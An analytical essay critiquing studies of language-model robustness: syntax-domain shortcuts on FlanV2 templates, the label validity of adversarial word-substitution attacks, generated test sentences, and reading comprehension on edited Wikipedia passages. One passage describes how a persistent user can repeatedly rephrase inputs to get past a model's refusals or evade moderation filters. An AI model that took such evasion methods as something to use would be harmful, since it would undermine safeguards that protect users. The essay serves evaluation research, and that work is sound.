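The second part of the study looked for the same behaviour in models that the researchers had not trained themselves. They used FlanV2, a collection that turns existing datasets into instructions by inserting each item into one of a fixed set of templates. Here a subject area is a dataset, such as Sentiment140, which consists of tweets labelled by sentiment, or E-SNLI, a version of SNLI with explanations. Of the four models, only OLMo-2-7B is known to have trained on these data. The table gives accuracy on Sentiment140, in-domain first and cross-domain second:

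| Model | Synonym | Antonym | Disfluent | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 85% → 48% | 46% → 33% | 15% → 14% | 59% → 24% |
| GPT-4o | 69% → 36% | 50% → 14% | 50% → 50% | 75% → 57% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% → 44% | 50% → 44% | 25% → 44% | 88% → 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33% → 33% | 67% → 22% | 83% → 56% | 50% → 67% |

Performance fell on synonym prompts, with GPT-4o dropping from 69% to 36%. Shaib and colleagues conclude from these drops that even large, fully trained models rely on the link between sentence structure and subject area.

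The paper does not state how many prompts each figure is based on, but the samples look small, because GPT-4o's four in-domain figures are all multiples of 1/16 and its four cross-domain figures are all multiples of 1/14. If the synonym result is 11 out of 16 in-domain against 5 out of 14 cross-domain, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven (Fisher's exact test).

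Some results also suggest that the scores measure more than whether the model understood the instruction. On E-SNLI, GPT-4o scored 89% in-domain with nonsense instructions but only 44% with synonyms. The scoring searched each reply for the correct label, so "yes" instead of "entailment" would count as wrong, and the form of the reply may have mattered as much as its content. A prompt with a nonsense instruction may also still contain enough information to do the task. In the examples from Sentiment140, the prompt contains a tweet and ends with "positive, negative, neutral", and a capable model could guess the task from these.

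### Sorting by the model's own answers

The most serious problem with the second test is how it classifies templates as in-domain. Researchers cannot look up which templates appeared with which dataset in a closed model's training data, so Shaib and colleagues infer it from the model's answers to the exact prompts. If the model labels a tweet correctly with templates 1, 2 and 4 out of five, those count as in-domain for that tweet, and templates 3 and 5 count as cross-domain. The researchers drop items that the model gets right with every template, then compare the two groups on the other four versions of the prompts.

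This rule can produce a gap even if structure has no effect. This objection is not in the paper, but it follows from the procedure. A synonym prompt closely resembles the exact prompt it replaces, so whatever made the exact prompt hard probably makes the synonym prompt hard too. The cross-domain group contains only prompts that the model already failed in their original wording, so it is likely to score lower.

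An invented example gives an idea of the size of this effect. Take 100 combinations of a tweet and a template. On 50 easy ones the model is right 90% of the time, and on 50 hard ones 30% of the time, regardless of where the template comes from. In the first round, it gets 45 easy and 15 hard combinations right, and these 60 become the in-domain group. The other 40, of which 5 are easy and 35 hard, become the cross-domain group. If the synonym versions are exactly as difficult as the originals, the expected scores are

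in-domain: (45 × 0.9 + 15 × 0.3) / 60 = 75%
cross-domain: (5 × 0.9 + 35 × 0.3) / 40 = 37.5%.

The gap of 37.5 points is about as large as OLMo-2-7B's, although this imaginary model has learned nothing about structure and subject.

Combinations can be hard because the tweet is ambiguous. One tweet in the study says that tonight's film is *Serendipity*, on VHS. It is labelled "positive", but "neutral" would be just as defensible. The wording of the instruction can also make a combination hard. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) had language models grade answers and summaries under five instructions that meant the same thing but were worded differently. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. Repeating an identical prompt gave an average agreement of 0.89, whereas GPT-4o's agreement across the different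 wordings averaged only 0.42. Wording can thus change a model's answers considerably even when the subject area stays the same.

It is unclear how much of the reported drop comes from the sorting. The share depends on how consistently a model repeats its errors when the wording changes. On E-SNLI, Llama 4 Maverick scored 84% on in-domain synonym prompts and 81% on cross-domain ones, so its earlier errors hardly carried over. Shaib and colleagues interpret this as memorisation of the test items, but the scores would also fit a model that makes errors more or less at random.

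The paraphrases partly test the role of structure. They abandon the template, so a gap on paraphrases cannot come from it. On Sentiment140, OLMo-2-7B's gap was 35 points for paraphrases and 37 for synonyms, so structure can explain very little of it. GPT-4o's gap was 18 points for paraphrases and 33 for synonyms, and on E-SNLI it was 12 and 23. Structure could explain why GPT-4o's gap was larger for synonyms, but synonym prompts are also closer to the exact prompts in other ways, so errors would carry over to them more easily.

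A better control is to sort the templates by the training data instead of the model's answers, which is possible for OLMo-2-7B because its training data are public. Researchers could write the same request in structures that appeared with Sentiment140 in training and in structures that appeared only with other datasets. Repeating this for a second dataset, with the roles of the structures reversed, would also let them account for some structures being harder than others. A clumsy structure would lower accuracy on both datasets, while a learned link between structure and subject would lower it only where the two do not match.

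For closed models, researchers could run the original procedure on a comparison model that never trained on FlanV2. Any gap in that model's scores could not come from templates learned from FlanV2, and would indicate how much the sorting contributes.

Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they cannot confirm that these models trained on FlanV2. The scores of the remaining model, OLMo-2-7B, do not match the paper's profile of a model that relies on sentence structure. Such a model should do well on in-domain antonym and disfluent prompts, but on Sentiment140, OLMo-2-7B scored 46% with antonym prompts and 15% with disfluent ones, where guessing among the three options would give 33%.

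### Evidence from newer models

The study did not include reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, and there seems to be no published replication on models released in 2026. The closest recent evidence comes from *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026), which tested 23 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It rewrote the questions of three benchmarks, either by replacing words with synonyms and keeping the structure, or by keeping the words and changing the structure, for example from active to passive.

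On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, changing the sentence structure of questions lowered scores by an average of 1.64 points, while replacing words with synonyms lowered them by 7.72. On a reading comprehension test, the drops were 2.72 and 3.38 points. If models relied mainly on structure to recognise what a question is about, one would expect changing the structure to lower scores more. However, most of the new structures are common in English, so the models may have seen them with the same subjects. Some of the synonyms also changed the meaning. In a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the correct answer changed from "Hierarchy of needs", the name of his theory, to "Ladder of necessities". Part of the 7.72-point drop therefore reflects lost information rather than a dependence on familiar words.

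Other studies find that structure matters more in some tasks than in others. *Syntactic Blind Spots* (2025) reports that models often fail mathematics questions with unfamiliar sentence structures, and that even strong models do better when the same question is phrased more familiarly. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) finds that models can also rely too little on structure. Its 9,720 test items contain clauses nested inside other clauses, as in the title. As the sentences became more complex, models relied more on plausibility and less on grammar. Reasoning models were more accurate, but some still rejected correct answers because they were implausible.

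Comparing reasoning and non-reasoning variants within one model family could show whether reasoning reduces the dependence on sentence structure. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026) makes this comparison on ethical questions, using the same settings for the variants. It notes that the variants may also differ in training data or architecture, so reasoning may not be the cause of a difference between them.

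A repeat of another well-known test suggests that any replication should begin by checking the test items. GSM-Symbolic altered school mathematics problems to see whether models rely on familiar patterns. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* repeated the test in March 2026 on GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The drop in accuracy reappeared, but it was much smaller without the items in which supposedly irrelevant information could reasonably affect the answer. The vague sentences about "a fundamental association" may well need similar checking.

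### Rare inputs that someone looks for

Sentiment140 contains real tweets, but the instructions added to them are artificial. Few users would type "What is not the attitude of this bulletin?", one of the antonym prompts. People usually ask for a tweet's sentiment in ordinary words, so the model rarely has to infer the task from sentence structure. Even if models rely on structure, the effect on ordinary requests could be small.

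This is less reassuring when users choose their inputs on purpose. Shaib and colleagues also report that dependence on structure can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests. Someone trying to get past a refusal will look for wording that works, even if other people rarely write that way.

In ordinary use, a high error rate on a kind of input that appears once in a million requests barely affects a model's overall accuracy. But a user who benefits from the error can send that kind of input every time, and other people can do the same if they learn the wording.

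Such a user can also try again after a failure. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. A model that handles 98% of these inputs correctly would therefore look reliable in a test that measures average accuracy, but would offer little protection against a persistent user.

This argument applies only where somebody gains from the error. A company that sorts its own customer messages has no reason to phrase its instructions strangely, and nobody gains much when a model answers "France" to a meaningless question. But the people who write the messages might phrase them strangely to get, for example, spam past a filter or an abusive comment past a moderator. A test for a spurious pattern is then useful even if the pattern is rare in ordinary text, provided the test also checks that somebody would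 want the resulting error.

According to Zewe, the researchers have not yet tested any remedies but want to study training data with more varied templates. Such data could remove the link between structure and subject for all users, but it could also create new shortcuts. In the experiments on HANS, BERT learned some new shortcuts from the sentences that McCoy and colleagues had added to remove an old one.

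## Whether generated sentences read naturally and keep their labels

"Ultimately this is a frustrating patchwork" comes from a negative film review. A testing program replaced "frustrating" with "sparkling" but kept the label "negative". A classifier that labels the new sentence positive is right, but the test counts its answer as an error. In *AEON*, Huang, He and colleagues (2022) had people check 500 test cases counted as errors and found that 44% were false alarms.

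Most of the programs that researchers have audited in this way are word-swapping attacks, which do not start from a spurious pattern, so their error rates do not apply to HANS or to the hard items in *HypoNLI*. But several pattern-based tests also edit sentences, and those edits can make the original label wrong in the same ways.

### What people found in 500 failures

Huang and colleagues used five datasets: film reviews, Yelp reviews, SNLI, MNLI and pairs of Quora questions that may or may not have the same meaning. For each dataset, they altered 400 texts with each of four techniques, which gave 8,000 test cases. Three techniques search for substitute words that change the prediction. The fourth, CheckList, makes random changes that are supposed to preserve the label, such as contracting "is not" or changing a name. The predictions of BERT classifiers differed from the assigned label in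 3,262 cases, or 40.8%.

The audit covered 100 of these failures per dataset. Three people rated each case from 1 to 5 for fluency and for how well it kept the original meaning, and also labelled it themselves.

| Finding | Share of the 500 failures |
|---|---|
| changed meaning | 71% |
| unnatural | 57% |
| both faults | 43% |
| neither fault | 15% |
| changed label (false alarm) | 44% |

*AEON* describes the 44% as a share of all generated test cases, but the audit included only failures. It also states that 1,435 of the 8,000 cases revealed real errors. That number is 44% of 3,262, so it must be the estimated number of false alarms. The estimate for real errors would be about 1,827.

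A change in meaning often leaves the label intact. Since 71% of the failures had changed in meaning and only 44% in label, at least 27% changed in meaning but kept their label. The same edit can also preserve the label in one task and change it in another. Replacing "at home" with "at cinema" in a positive film review leaves the review positive. But in natural language inference, if the hypothesis is "I went out for the movie", making that edit to the premise turns a contradiction into an entailment.

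The audit included no unaltered texts for comparison, so some of the 44% may be labels that were already wrong or debatable in the original texts. Some of the reviews that Dyrmishi and colleagues used had such labels.

### How wrong labels inflate a failure rate

Mislabeled sentences make up a disproportionate share of a good model's recorded failures, because the model is marked wrong when it classifies them correctly. Suppose a sentiment test has 1,000 altered sentences, 200 of which no longer match their labels, and a model judges the true sentiment correctly 90% of the time. It would be marked wrong on about 180 of the 200 mislabeled sentences and about 80 of the other 800.

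| Sentences | Number | Model is right | Test counts as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| label still fits | 800 | 720 | 80 |
| label no longer fits | 200 | 180 | 180 |

The measured failure rate is 26%, but the model is wrong only 10% of the time. Only 20% of the labels are wrong, yet in 69% of the 260 failures the model was right and the label was wrong. The test also counts 20 real errors as correct because the model's answer matched the outdated label.

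With two labels, a true error rate *e* and a share *w* of wrong labels, the reported failure rate is

(1 − w)e + w(1 − e) = e + w(1 − 2e).

Removing the estimated false alarms in *AEON* would lower the failure rate across the 8,000 cases from 40.8% to about 23%. The true error rate could be higher, because nobody checked the cases that the classifiers passed.

If two models are tested on the same sentences, wrong labels shrink the gap between their error rates but need not change their ranking. With *w* = 0.2, models with true error rates of 5% and 15% would have reported rates of 23% and 29%. But attacks usually generate different sentences for each model, so one model's test may contain more wrong labels than the other's, which can change the ranking.

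Attacks also tend to produce wrong labels, because the surest way to change an accurate classifier's prediction is to change the sentiment.

### Why the substitutes go wrong

The techniques differ greatly in how often they preserve the label. Dyrmishi and colleagues tested nine attacks on reviews, and people gave the original label to between 55% and 88% of the altered texts, depending on the attack. Four attacks, including the widely used TextFooler, scored between 84% and 88%, not significantly below the score for unaltered reviews. BAE and CLARE scored lowest, at 55%. Both use a language model to fill a gap in the sentence, and a word that fits the gap can mean the opposite of the original.

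*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) gives this as a likely reason for its own poor result. Human judges found that 7% of its altered texts, all from a fact-checking dataset, kept their original meaning, 63% had a different meaning, and 30% made no sense.

Synonym dictionaries cause a different problem, because a word with several senses can be replaced by a synonym for the wrong one. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) found that four common substitution methods often produce ungrammatical sentences or change the meaning, partly because they ignore word senses. In an example from *AEON*, an iPhone that was "100% charged" became "100% indicted".

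Attacks compare numerical representations of the words or sentences to filter out bad substitutes. But words with opposite meanings often occur in similar contexts and so get similar representations. According to Huang and colleagues, BERT's representations of "reject" and "accept" have a similarity of 0.846, where 1 is the maximum.

They therefore built a filter that compares the few words around each change as well as the whole text. It also scores fluency by how well a language model can predict each word from the rest. On the 500 failures, the filter reduced the share of false alarms from 44% to 26%. They do not report how many real errors it discarded, and they may have chosen its thresholds using the same cases.

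They also report that the meaning score detects inconsistent cases with an average precision of 69%. Average precision measures how well a score ranks the inconsistent cases above the others. This result is harder to interpret, because a random ranking would get about 71%, the share of inconsistent cases found in the audit. The score clearly beats chance on another measure, so the researchers presumably defined inconsistent cases differently here.

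*AEON* gives an example in which an attack changed "powerful" to "terrible" in a review calling a film "a powerful, naturally dramatic piece of low-budget filmmaking". The new sentence is fluent, but its original label is now wrong. Newer attacks have not solved the problem of fluency. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) shows the same sentence altered to call the film "a emphatic , naturally whopping piece", which is still more or less praise but reads unnaturally. In *LBA* (2026), GPT-4o rated the output of five recent attacks, and the fluency scores on film reviews ranged from 28% to 38%.

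### People do not do much better

In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could find better substitute words than programs do. They asked 43 crowd workers to fool a RoBERTa sentiment classifier by replacing single words in film reviews while preserving the meaning and grammar. The workers saw which words mattered most to the classifier and how each change affected its prediction. Four automated attacks then altered the same 170 reviews, and other people rated the results.

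| Source of the changes | Prediction flipped | Flipped reviews that kept their sentiment | Reviews with more grammar errors than before |
|---|---|---|---|
| people | 49% | 58% | 35% |
| genetic algorithm | 38% | 86% | 37% |
| TextFooler | 99% | 93% | 57% |
| BAE | 43% | 82% | 92% |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 22% |

People flipped the classifier's prediction in about half the reviews, but many of their changes also reversed the sentiment. Only about 28% of their attempts both fooled the classifier and kept the sentiment, compared with about 92% for TextFooler. However, people's successful attempts took 11 queries to the classifier on average, while the automated attacks needed between about 290 and 141,000.

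Among flipped reviews that kept their sentiment, fluency ratings did not differ significantly between the human examples and those from any of the attacks. This is weak evidence that they were equally fluent, because fewer than 50 of the human examples qualified. For the genetic algorithm, the data are consistent with text anywhere from slightly less natural than people's to 1.2 standard deviations more natural, a large difference.

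BAE preserved the sentiment of 82% of the IMDb reviews in Mozes and colleagues' study, but only 55% of the reviews in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study. Length may partly explain the difference, because IMDb reviews are long and Dyrmishi and colleagues also included single sentences from reviews. In one IMDb review, TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest", which turned the sentence into praise, but readers still rated the whole review as very negative because the rest of it was. Dyrmishi and colleagues also chose their examples to cover small and large changes equally, so heavily altered texts may be over-represented.

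The restriction to single words may be the real obstacle. In a warm-up task, the same workers tried to fool the classifier with whole reviews and succeeded 80% of the time, but the study did not analyse whether those reviews expressed the intended sentiment.

### A stricter measure of attack success

An attack's success rate is usually the share of correctly classified texts for which it finds a change that makes the model's answer differ from the original label. Gupta and colleagues argue that this exaggerates success, and add two conditions. In their notation, C is the set of texts that the model got right before the attack, and each square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise:

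usual rate = (1/|C|) Σ [prediction ≠ original label]

corrected rate = (1/|C|) Σ [prediction ≠ original label] × [correct label unchanged] × [detector does not flag the text].

The detector is a BERT classifier that separates real texts from altered ones. It wrongly flagged 6.6% of real MNLI items and 0.8% of real news items, so it would rarely interfere with ordinary use. GPT-4 judged whether the correct label had changed. When attacks had to evade the detector and keep the correct label, TextFooler's success rate against GPT-2 XL on MNLI fell from 94.9% to 6%.

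Wrong labels cannot account for most of this drop. On average across the study's 19 models, TextFooler changed the correct label of about 40% of MNLI items. If GPT-2 XL was typical, wrong labels explain at most 40 of the 89 points, and the detector explains the rest. The researchers trained the detector on TextFooler's own output, which made detection unusually easy. DeepWordBug, which misspells words instead of replacing them, was less affected, but its success rate still fell by 51.5 points on MNLI and 20.3 points on news.

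The detector matters to a company that wants to know whether an attacker could get past its whole system. It doesn't show whether the model understands the text, because a wrong answer is still wrong even if the detector would have blocked the input. Only the label condition is relevant when judging a model's errors.

Even the 40% figure is uncertain. When a researcher labelled samples of the altered MNLI items, GPT-4 agreed with the researcher's label on only 80–84% of them. If GPT-4 mislabels a fifth of the items, about 20% would seem to have a new label even if none had changed. On the other hand, the researcher found 35% of TextFooler's altered MNLI items invalid because they were incomprehensible or fell between two labels, so neither the old label nor a new one is clearly correct for them.

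Earlier work found a similar drop without using a detector. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) studied two attacks that replace words with synonyms and found that 38% of the changes introduced grammar errors. When they tightened the filters to better preserve meaning and grammar, the attacks' success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points. Stricter filters also reject some good substitutes, so this drop doesn't mean that 70% of the original successes were invalid.

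### What carries over to pattern-based tests

The audits matter least for *HypoNLI*, which uses existing items, and HANS, which uses fixed templates, because neither involves a search that could favour sentences with wrong labels.

Counterfactual edits are closer to the audited attacks. Some of *UNMASK*'s edits changed the correct label, and even revisions that Wikipedia editors make for their own reasons can change the answer to a question. Language models write more fluently than the older word-swapping programs, but their fluent rewrites can still have the wrong label. In *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-written text, at least 92% of 300 rewrites were fluent and on topic.

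Edits that accidentally change a sentence's label are especially misleading in a pattern-based test, because a correct answer can then look like use of the shortcut. Suppose a researcher inserts "not" into entailed hypotheses and tries to keep them entailed. If an edit accidentally creates a contradiction, a model that interprets the sentence correctly will answer "contradiction", as will a model that merely relies on "not", and the test will count both answers as evidence of the shortcut. People who don't know which pattern is being tested should therefore label the edited sentences, along with some unedited ones for comparison.

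### Writing new text around influential words

A program can write a new sentence instead of swapping words in an existing one. In *NaturalAdversaries*, Gabriel, Palangi and Choi (2022) first estimated how much each word contributed to a classifier's decision and kept the top 20%. They then trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write a text from those words and the text's label. To produce test cases, they gave GPT-2 the influential words with the opposite label. For example, GPT-2 would use words that had led the classifier to answer "contradiction" to write a pair meant to be an entailment.

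This method is closer to a pattern-based test than word swapping is, because the words that influence the classifier may be shortcuts. One version estimates a word's influence from the classifier's predictions alone, while the other uses its internal calculations. The training texts came from DynaHate and ANLI, two datasets of texts that people wrote to fool hate speech detectors and NLI models, respectively.

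Crowd workers judged 150 examples per method. They supplied the correct label for each one, so the test did not depend on whether GPT-2 had followed its instructions. They also said whether each text was coherent, well formed and likely to have been written by a person.

| Method | Natural: hate speech | Natural: NLI | Fooled classifier: hate speech | Fooled classifier: NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
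| TextFooler | 53% | 57% | 69% | 57% |
| HotFlip (another word-swapping attack) | 27% | 64% | 30% | 33% |
| *NaturalAdversaries*, predictions only | 67% | 73% | 30% | 31% |
| *NaturalAdversaries*, internal calculations | 73% | 89% | 21% | 27% |

The new texts read more naturally than TextFooler's but fooled the classifier less often. Without ratings of the original DynaHate and ANLI texts, it is hard to tell how close the new texts' ratings of 73% and 89% are to those human writing would get.

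The labels for hate speech are also doubtful, because a text counted as toxic if just one of three workers thought so. If each worker independently had a 10% chance of calling a harmless text toxic, 27% of harmless texts (1 − 0.9³) would be mislabeled. In one supposed classifier error, a commenter welcomes a vaccine's popularity but wonders whether it is good for democracy. The official label is toxic, but many readers would agree with the classifier that the comment is not.

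It is also unclear whether the influential words caused the errors. On both tasks, the version that uses internal calculations fooled a second classifier more often than the one it had analysed (36% against 21% for hate speech, and 42% against 27% for NLI). If the errors came from the first classifier's own shortcuts, one would expect that classifier to be fooled more often. The second classifiers had trained on different data, which may have made them worse at the task; for NLI, the data came from a task about whether a sentence answers a question. A useful control would be to give GPT-2 random words from the same texts and see whether the error rate drops.

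Gabriel and colleagues also briefly trained the classifiers on the 150 examples. The hate speech detector's score on HateCheck rose from 55.0 to 56.7, while the NLI model's score on SNLI-hard stayed at 77.0. Both are test sets for known weaknesses rather than samples of real text. The study shows that individual sentences look plausible, but it did not measure how often people write similar ones.

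### From generated sentences to templates

In *SYNTHEVAL*, Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2024) used a language model to look for weaknesses that people might not think of. For sentiment analysis, they took five words from each of 100,000 sentences in IMDb reviews and had the open model Llama 2 7B continue the text. Llama 2 and a sentiment classifier then labelled the new sentences. The researchers kept the 10,000 on which the two models' predictions differed most.

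People searched these sentences for recurring phrases and constructions, guessed why the classifier had failed, and wrote simple templates to test each guess. A disagreement only suggests that the classifier made a mistake, since either model could be wrong. The method also misses any weakness that both models share.

The researchers tested a DistilBERT and a RoBERTa classifier, which score 91.0% and 92.4% on the film-review sentences of SST-2. These are some of the templates with one noun and adjective filled in:

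| Sentence | Correct label | DistilBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| I was blown away by this book. | positive | 0% | 98.8% |
| This book is a perfect little atrocity | negative | 0% | 0% |
| I thought this book was awful. I was wrong. | positive | 2.8% | 10.2% |
| I thought this book was nice. I was wrong. | negative | 44.8% | 57.3% |

The paper's text describes both models as highly accurate on the last template, which is inconsistent with their scores. The scores for the first two templates each come from 83 sentences that differ only in the noun, so each score amounts to little more than one observation. Still, "blown away" is an ordinary expression, and a sentiment classifier that always misreads it has a real weakness.

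No one rated the template sentences for naturalness or checked their labels independently. This may not matter much for sentiment, because most of the sentences are short and clear, but it matters more for toxic language. One test inserted entries from Wikipedia's list of ethnic slurs into 60 harmless sentences and labelled all the results toxic. The list includes "Ann", "Jerry" and "Apple", so a detector that classifies "Jerry's dog is barking" as harmless is marked wrong. Zhao and colleagues concede that some of the words have harmless meanings, but false alarms on those words are still scored as correct.

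Llama 2, the generator, sometimes ended a sentence with random characters, so in another test the researchers added strings of 60 to 70 such characters to toxic sentences. RoBERTa's accuracy fell below 6%, but it was 100% when the strings were only ten characters long. Few people would type the longer strings, except perhaps to evade moderation.

The generator started from words in real reviews, but the researchers did not check how often the resulting patterns occur in real reviews. They could search a large collection of reviews for phrases such as "blown away by" and "I was wrong", then measure the classifiers' accuracy on the matching reviews. This would also show whether the errors persist when the rest of the review makes the writer's opinion clear.

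## Reading comprehension on real Wikipedia edits

Wikipedia's editors reword, extend and correct its articles, and the site keeps the earlier versions. Researchers can therefore collect pairs of passages that differ by real edits rather than changes designed to test a model. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) used such pairs to study *reading comprehension*, the task of answering a question from a passage. They took nine benchmarks with passages from Wikipedia, replaced the passages with edited versions and checked whether models still answered correctly.

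Only the passages in this test are natural data. In SQuAD, the best known of the benchmarks, crowd workers wrote the questions for the dataset. The test measures whether a model still answers correctly after ordinary edits to the passage. Because it isn't built around a spurious pattern, researchers have to work out afterwards whether a shortcut caused an error.

### Matching passages with edits

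For each Wikipedia article that a benchmark took passages from, a program collected the full edit history and compared each version with the previous one. When an editor had changed a paragraph, the program saved the paragraph from before and after the edit, as long as both were longer than 500 characters. It then searched the "before" paragraphs for the benchmark's passages and, if a passage had several matches, picked one at random.

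The questions and expected answers stayed the same, so an edit that deleted an answer would have made its question unfair. The program therefore kept an edited passage only if it still contained all the annotators' answers to at least one question. SQuAD 2.0 also includes questions that the passage does not answer. Annotators paired these questions with plausible wrong answers, which had to remain in the edited passage.

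This check compares strings of text, not meaning. If an editor corrects which of two people founded a company, both names may still be in the passage, but the expected answer is now wrong.

The random choice also doesn't account for how long each version was online. Some edits were vandalism that other editors reversed, perhaps within minutes, but the test counts them the same as wording that readers saw for years. So although the passages are real, the mix of edits may differ from what a system would encounter in use.

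### Small losses on the full test sets

Wu and colleagues first trained 16 encoder models, such as BERT, which mark the answer in the passage instead of writing one. They scored the models by F1, which measures how many words the model's answer shares with the expected one. Relative to the score on the original passages, F1 on the edited passages was 0.2–1.0% lower for SQuAD 1.1 and 0.4–1.5% lower for SQuAD 2.0. The largest drop for any question type was 3.06%, for one model on the answerable questions in SQuAD 2.0.

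All 16 models did worse on the answerable questions, but ten did slightly better on the unanswerable ones. The edits may have made these ten a little more likely to label a question unanswerable. This could happen if the questions share wording with the original passages and the edits removed some of it.

Models that write their answers were also fairly stable. For large language models, the score was the share of replies that contained an expected answer. Most of these models lost less than 1.4% on the full sets, and two results improved slightly. The exception was Falcon-7B, which lost 5.4% on SQuAD 2.0. The true effect on language models could be larger, because they may have seen SQuAD in training. A model that had memorized the original answer would be marked right whatever the edited passage said.

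### Choosing the challenge sets

The same study reports much larger losses on two challenge sets, one with 234 questions from SQuAD 1.1 and the other with 442 from SQuAD 2.0. Both contain only questions that at least one encoder model answered correctly with one version of the passage and incorrectly with the other. GPT-4o's score fell from 93.2% to 85.9% on the first set (a relative loss of 7.79%) and from 80.1% to 75.1% on the second (a relative loss of 6.22%). It got 17 fewer questions right on the first set and 22 fewer on the second.

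Smaller models lost more on the first set, and the contrast with the full sets is striking:

| SQuAD 1.1 | Change on the full set | Change on the challenge set |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +0.39% | −13.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.38% | −15.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.89% | −8.6% |

The selection can produce such a contrast by removing the edits that helped. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly with the original passages. After the edits, it gets 25 of those wrong but 15 others right, so its score falls by 1.1%, to 890. Suppose we then keep only the 100 questions on which another model failed after the edit. Because models tend to make similar errors, those 100 might include 12 of the 25 losses but only 2 of the 15 gains. The model's score on them would then fall by 10 points.

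Some edits improve a model's answers. One SQuAD 2.0 passage lists three sources of tumour antigens, and the question asks for a fourth, which the passage does not mention. BERT wrongly answered with the third. After an editor added more examples of cancers caused by a virus, which were irrelevant to the question, BERT correctly found no answer. Wu and colleagues examined 85 such improvements, but the challenge sets exclude them.

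Some of these helpful edits may count as harmful ones. For each pair of passages, the selection program treated as the original whichever version led to more failures among the encoder models when the other was treated as the edit. If a model was wrong before an edit and right after it, reversing the order turns the improvement into a failure. The "original" still had to be a SQuAD passage, which limits how often this could happen.

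The challenge sets are useful for finding edits that confuse models. GPT-4o was not used to select the examples, so its losses in accuracy on them show that it shares some of the encoder models' difficulties. But the size of those losses is weak evidence of how much accuracy it would lose on an ordinary set of edited articles.

### Which edits cause errors

To find out what distinguishes harmful edits, annotators sorted two groups of edits by category: those after which at least one encoder model failed, and those after which all the encoder models were still right. The eight categories included copy-editing, added content, updated facts and vandalism. The mix of categories hardly differed between the groups. Copy-editing accounted for more than 40% of the failures and was about as common among the successes. The size of the edit made almost no difference either.

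The location of the edit mattered much more. Among answerable questions, the editor had changed the sentence containing the answer in 65.5% of the failures and 28.5% of the successes. The odds of such a change were about 4.8 times as high for failures as for successes.

This result fits a shortcut in which the model looks for a sentence that shares words with the question. One passage lists notable graduates of the University of Chicago, including a former CEO of Goldman Sachs. An editor added more names, among them a former chief operating officer of Goldman Sachs who had become CEO of another company. When asked which Goldman Sachs CEO had attended the university, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B named the right person before the edit and the newly added one after it. The new person's description also contains "CEO" and "Goldman Sachs".

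However, an edit can also make the answer sentence harder to understand, or stop it from supporting the answer. A more specific test would compare edits that remove words the answer sentence shares with the question to edits that change its other words. If models rely on shared words, the first kind should cause more errors.

### When an edit changes the right answer

Wu and colleagues also checked whether people could still answer the questions. Two annotators read the edited passages for 210 failures from SQuAD 2.0, and a third settled their disagreements. People found the expected answer in 86% of them. That is far better than the word-swapping attacks that Huang and colleagues audited, where 44% of the failures were false alarms. The true share of valid cases may be higher, because people also make mistakes on unedited passages.

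The remaining 14% could still matter for the challenge sets. If the same share applied to the 442 questions from SQuAD 2.0, people would not find the expected answer in the edited passage for about 62 of them. GPT-4o's net loss on this set was 22 questions, so invalid questions alone could account for it.

The largest losses in the study came from another benchmark, DROP, whose questions often require counting, adding or comparing facts from the passage. The scores of 13 language models fell by an average of 22.24%, and Wu and colleagues conclude that natural edits significantly impair this kind of reasoning. But the annotators checked only failures from SQuAD 2.0, and the automatic filter is much less reliable for DROP. For example, if a match report mentions three field goals and an editor adds a fourth that it had left out, the right answer to "How many field goals were there?" becomes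 4. The old answer, 3, may still appear elsewhere in the passage, such as in a score, so the question could pass the filter and a model that counts correctly would be marked wrong.

If the edits changed the right answer to 22% of the questions, a model that read both versions equally well would appear to lose about 22% of its score, whatever its accuracy. That would be a high share of questions, so changed answers may explain only part of the loss. To settle this, people would have to answer the DROP questions using both versions of each passage.

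The DROP test may also be small. Four of the 13 models had losses of almost exactly 1/3, 2/9, 1/5 and 2/11, which would be a strange coincidence if each model had answered thousands of questions. The losses also ranged widely, from 8% to 43%.

Harder questions can lead to larger losses even when they require no arithmetic. On three sets of questions that people had written to fool reading comprehension models, average losses were 11–13%. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, the average loss was 4.7%, and on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ it was 3.9%. These results suggest that losses on SQuAD were tiny partly because its questions are easy. But nobody checked whether these questions were still valid after the edits either. All of these tests also use only Wikipedia text, so they don't measure accuracy on questions about text from new sources.

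Artificial changes can also damage numbers. *Unsure but Certain* (2026) tested LLaDA, a language model, on school mathematics problems with two kinds of spelling error. The model solved 76.5% of the problems with real human misspellings, but only 37% when a program had swapped neighbouring characters. The collection of real misspellings contained no numerals, so the quantities in the problems stayed intact. Swapping characters can turn 15 into 51, and a model cannot be expected to solve a problem correctly after such a change.

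### Real misspellings in machine translation

Before the Wikipedia study, machine translation researchers had asked whether training on artificial changes prepares a model for natural ones. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) collected real misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history, language learners' writing and corrected essays. They replaced words in French, German and Czech sentences with these misspellings wherever they had one, which changed 40–51% of the words in the test data. For comparison, they created artificial errors by swapping or scrambling letters, or by replacing one letter with another from a neighbouring key.

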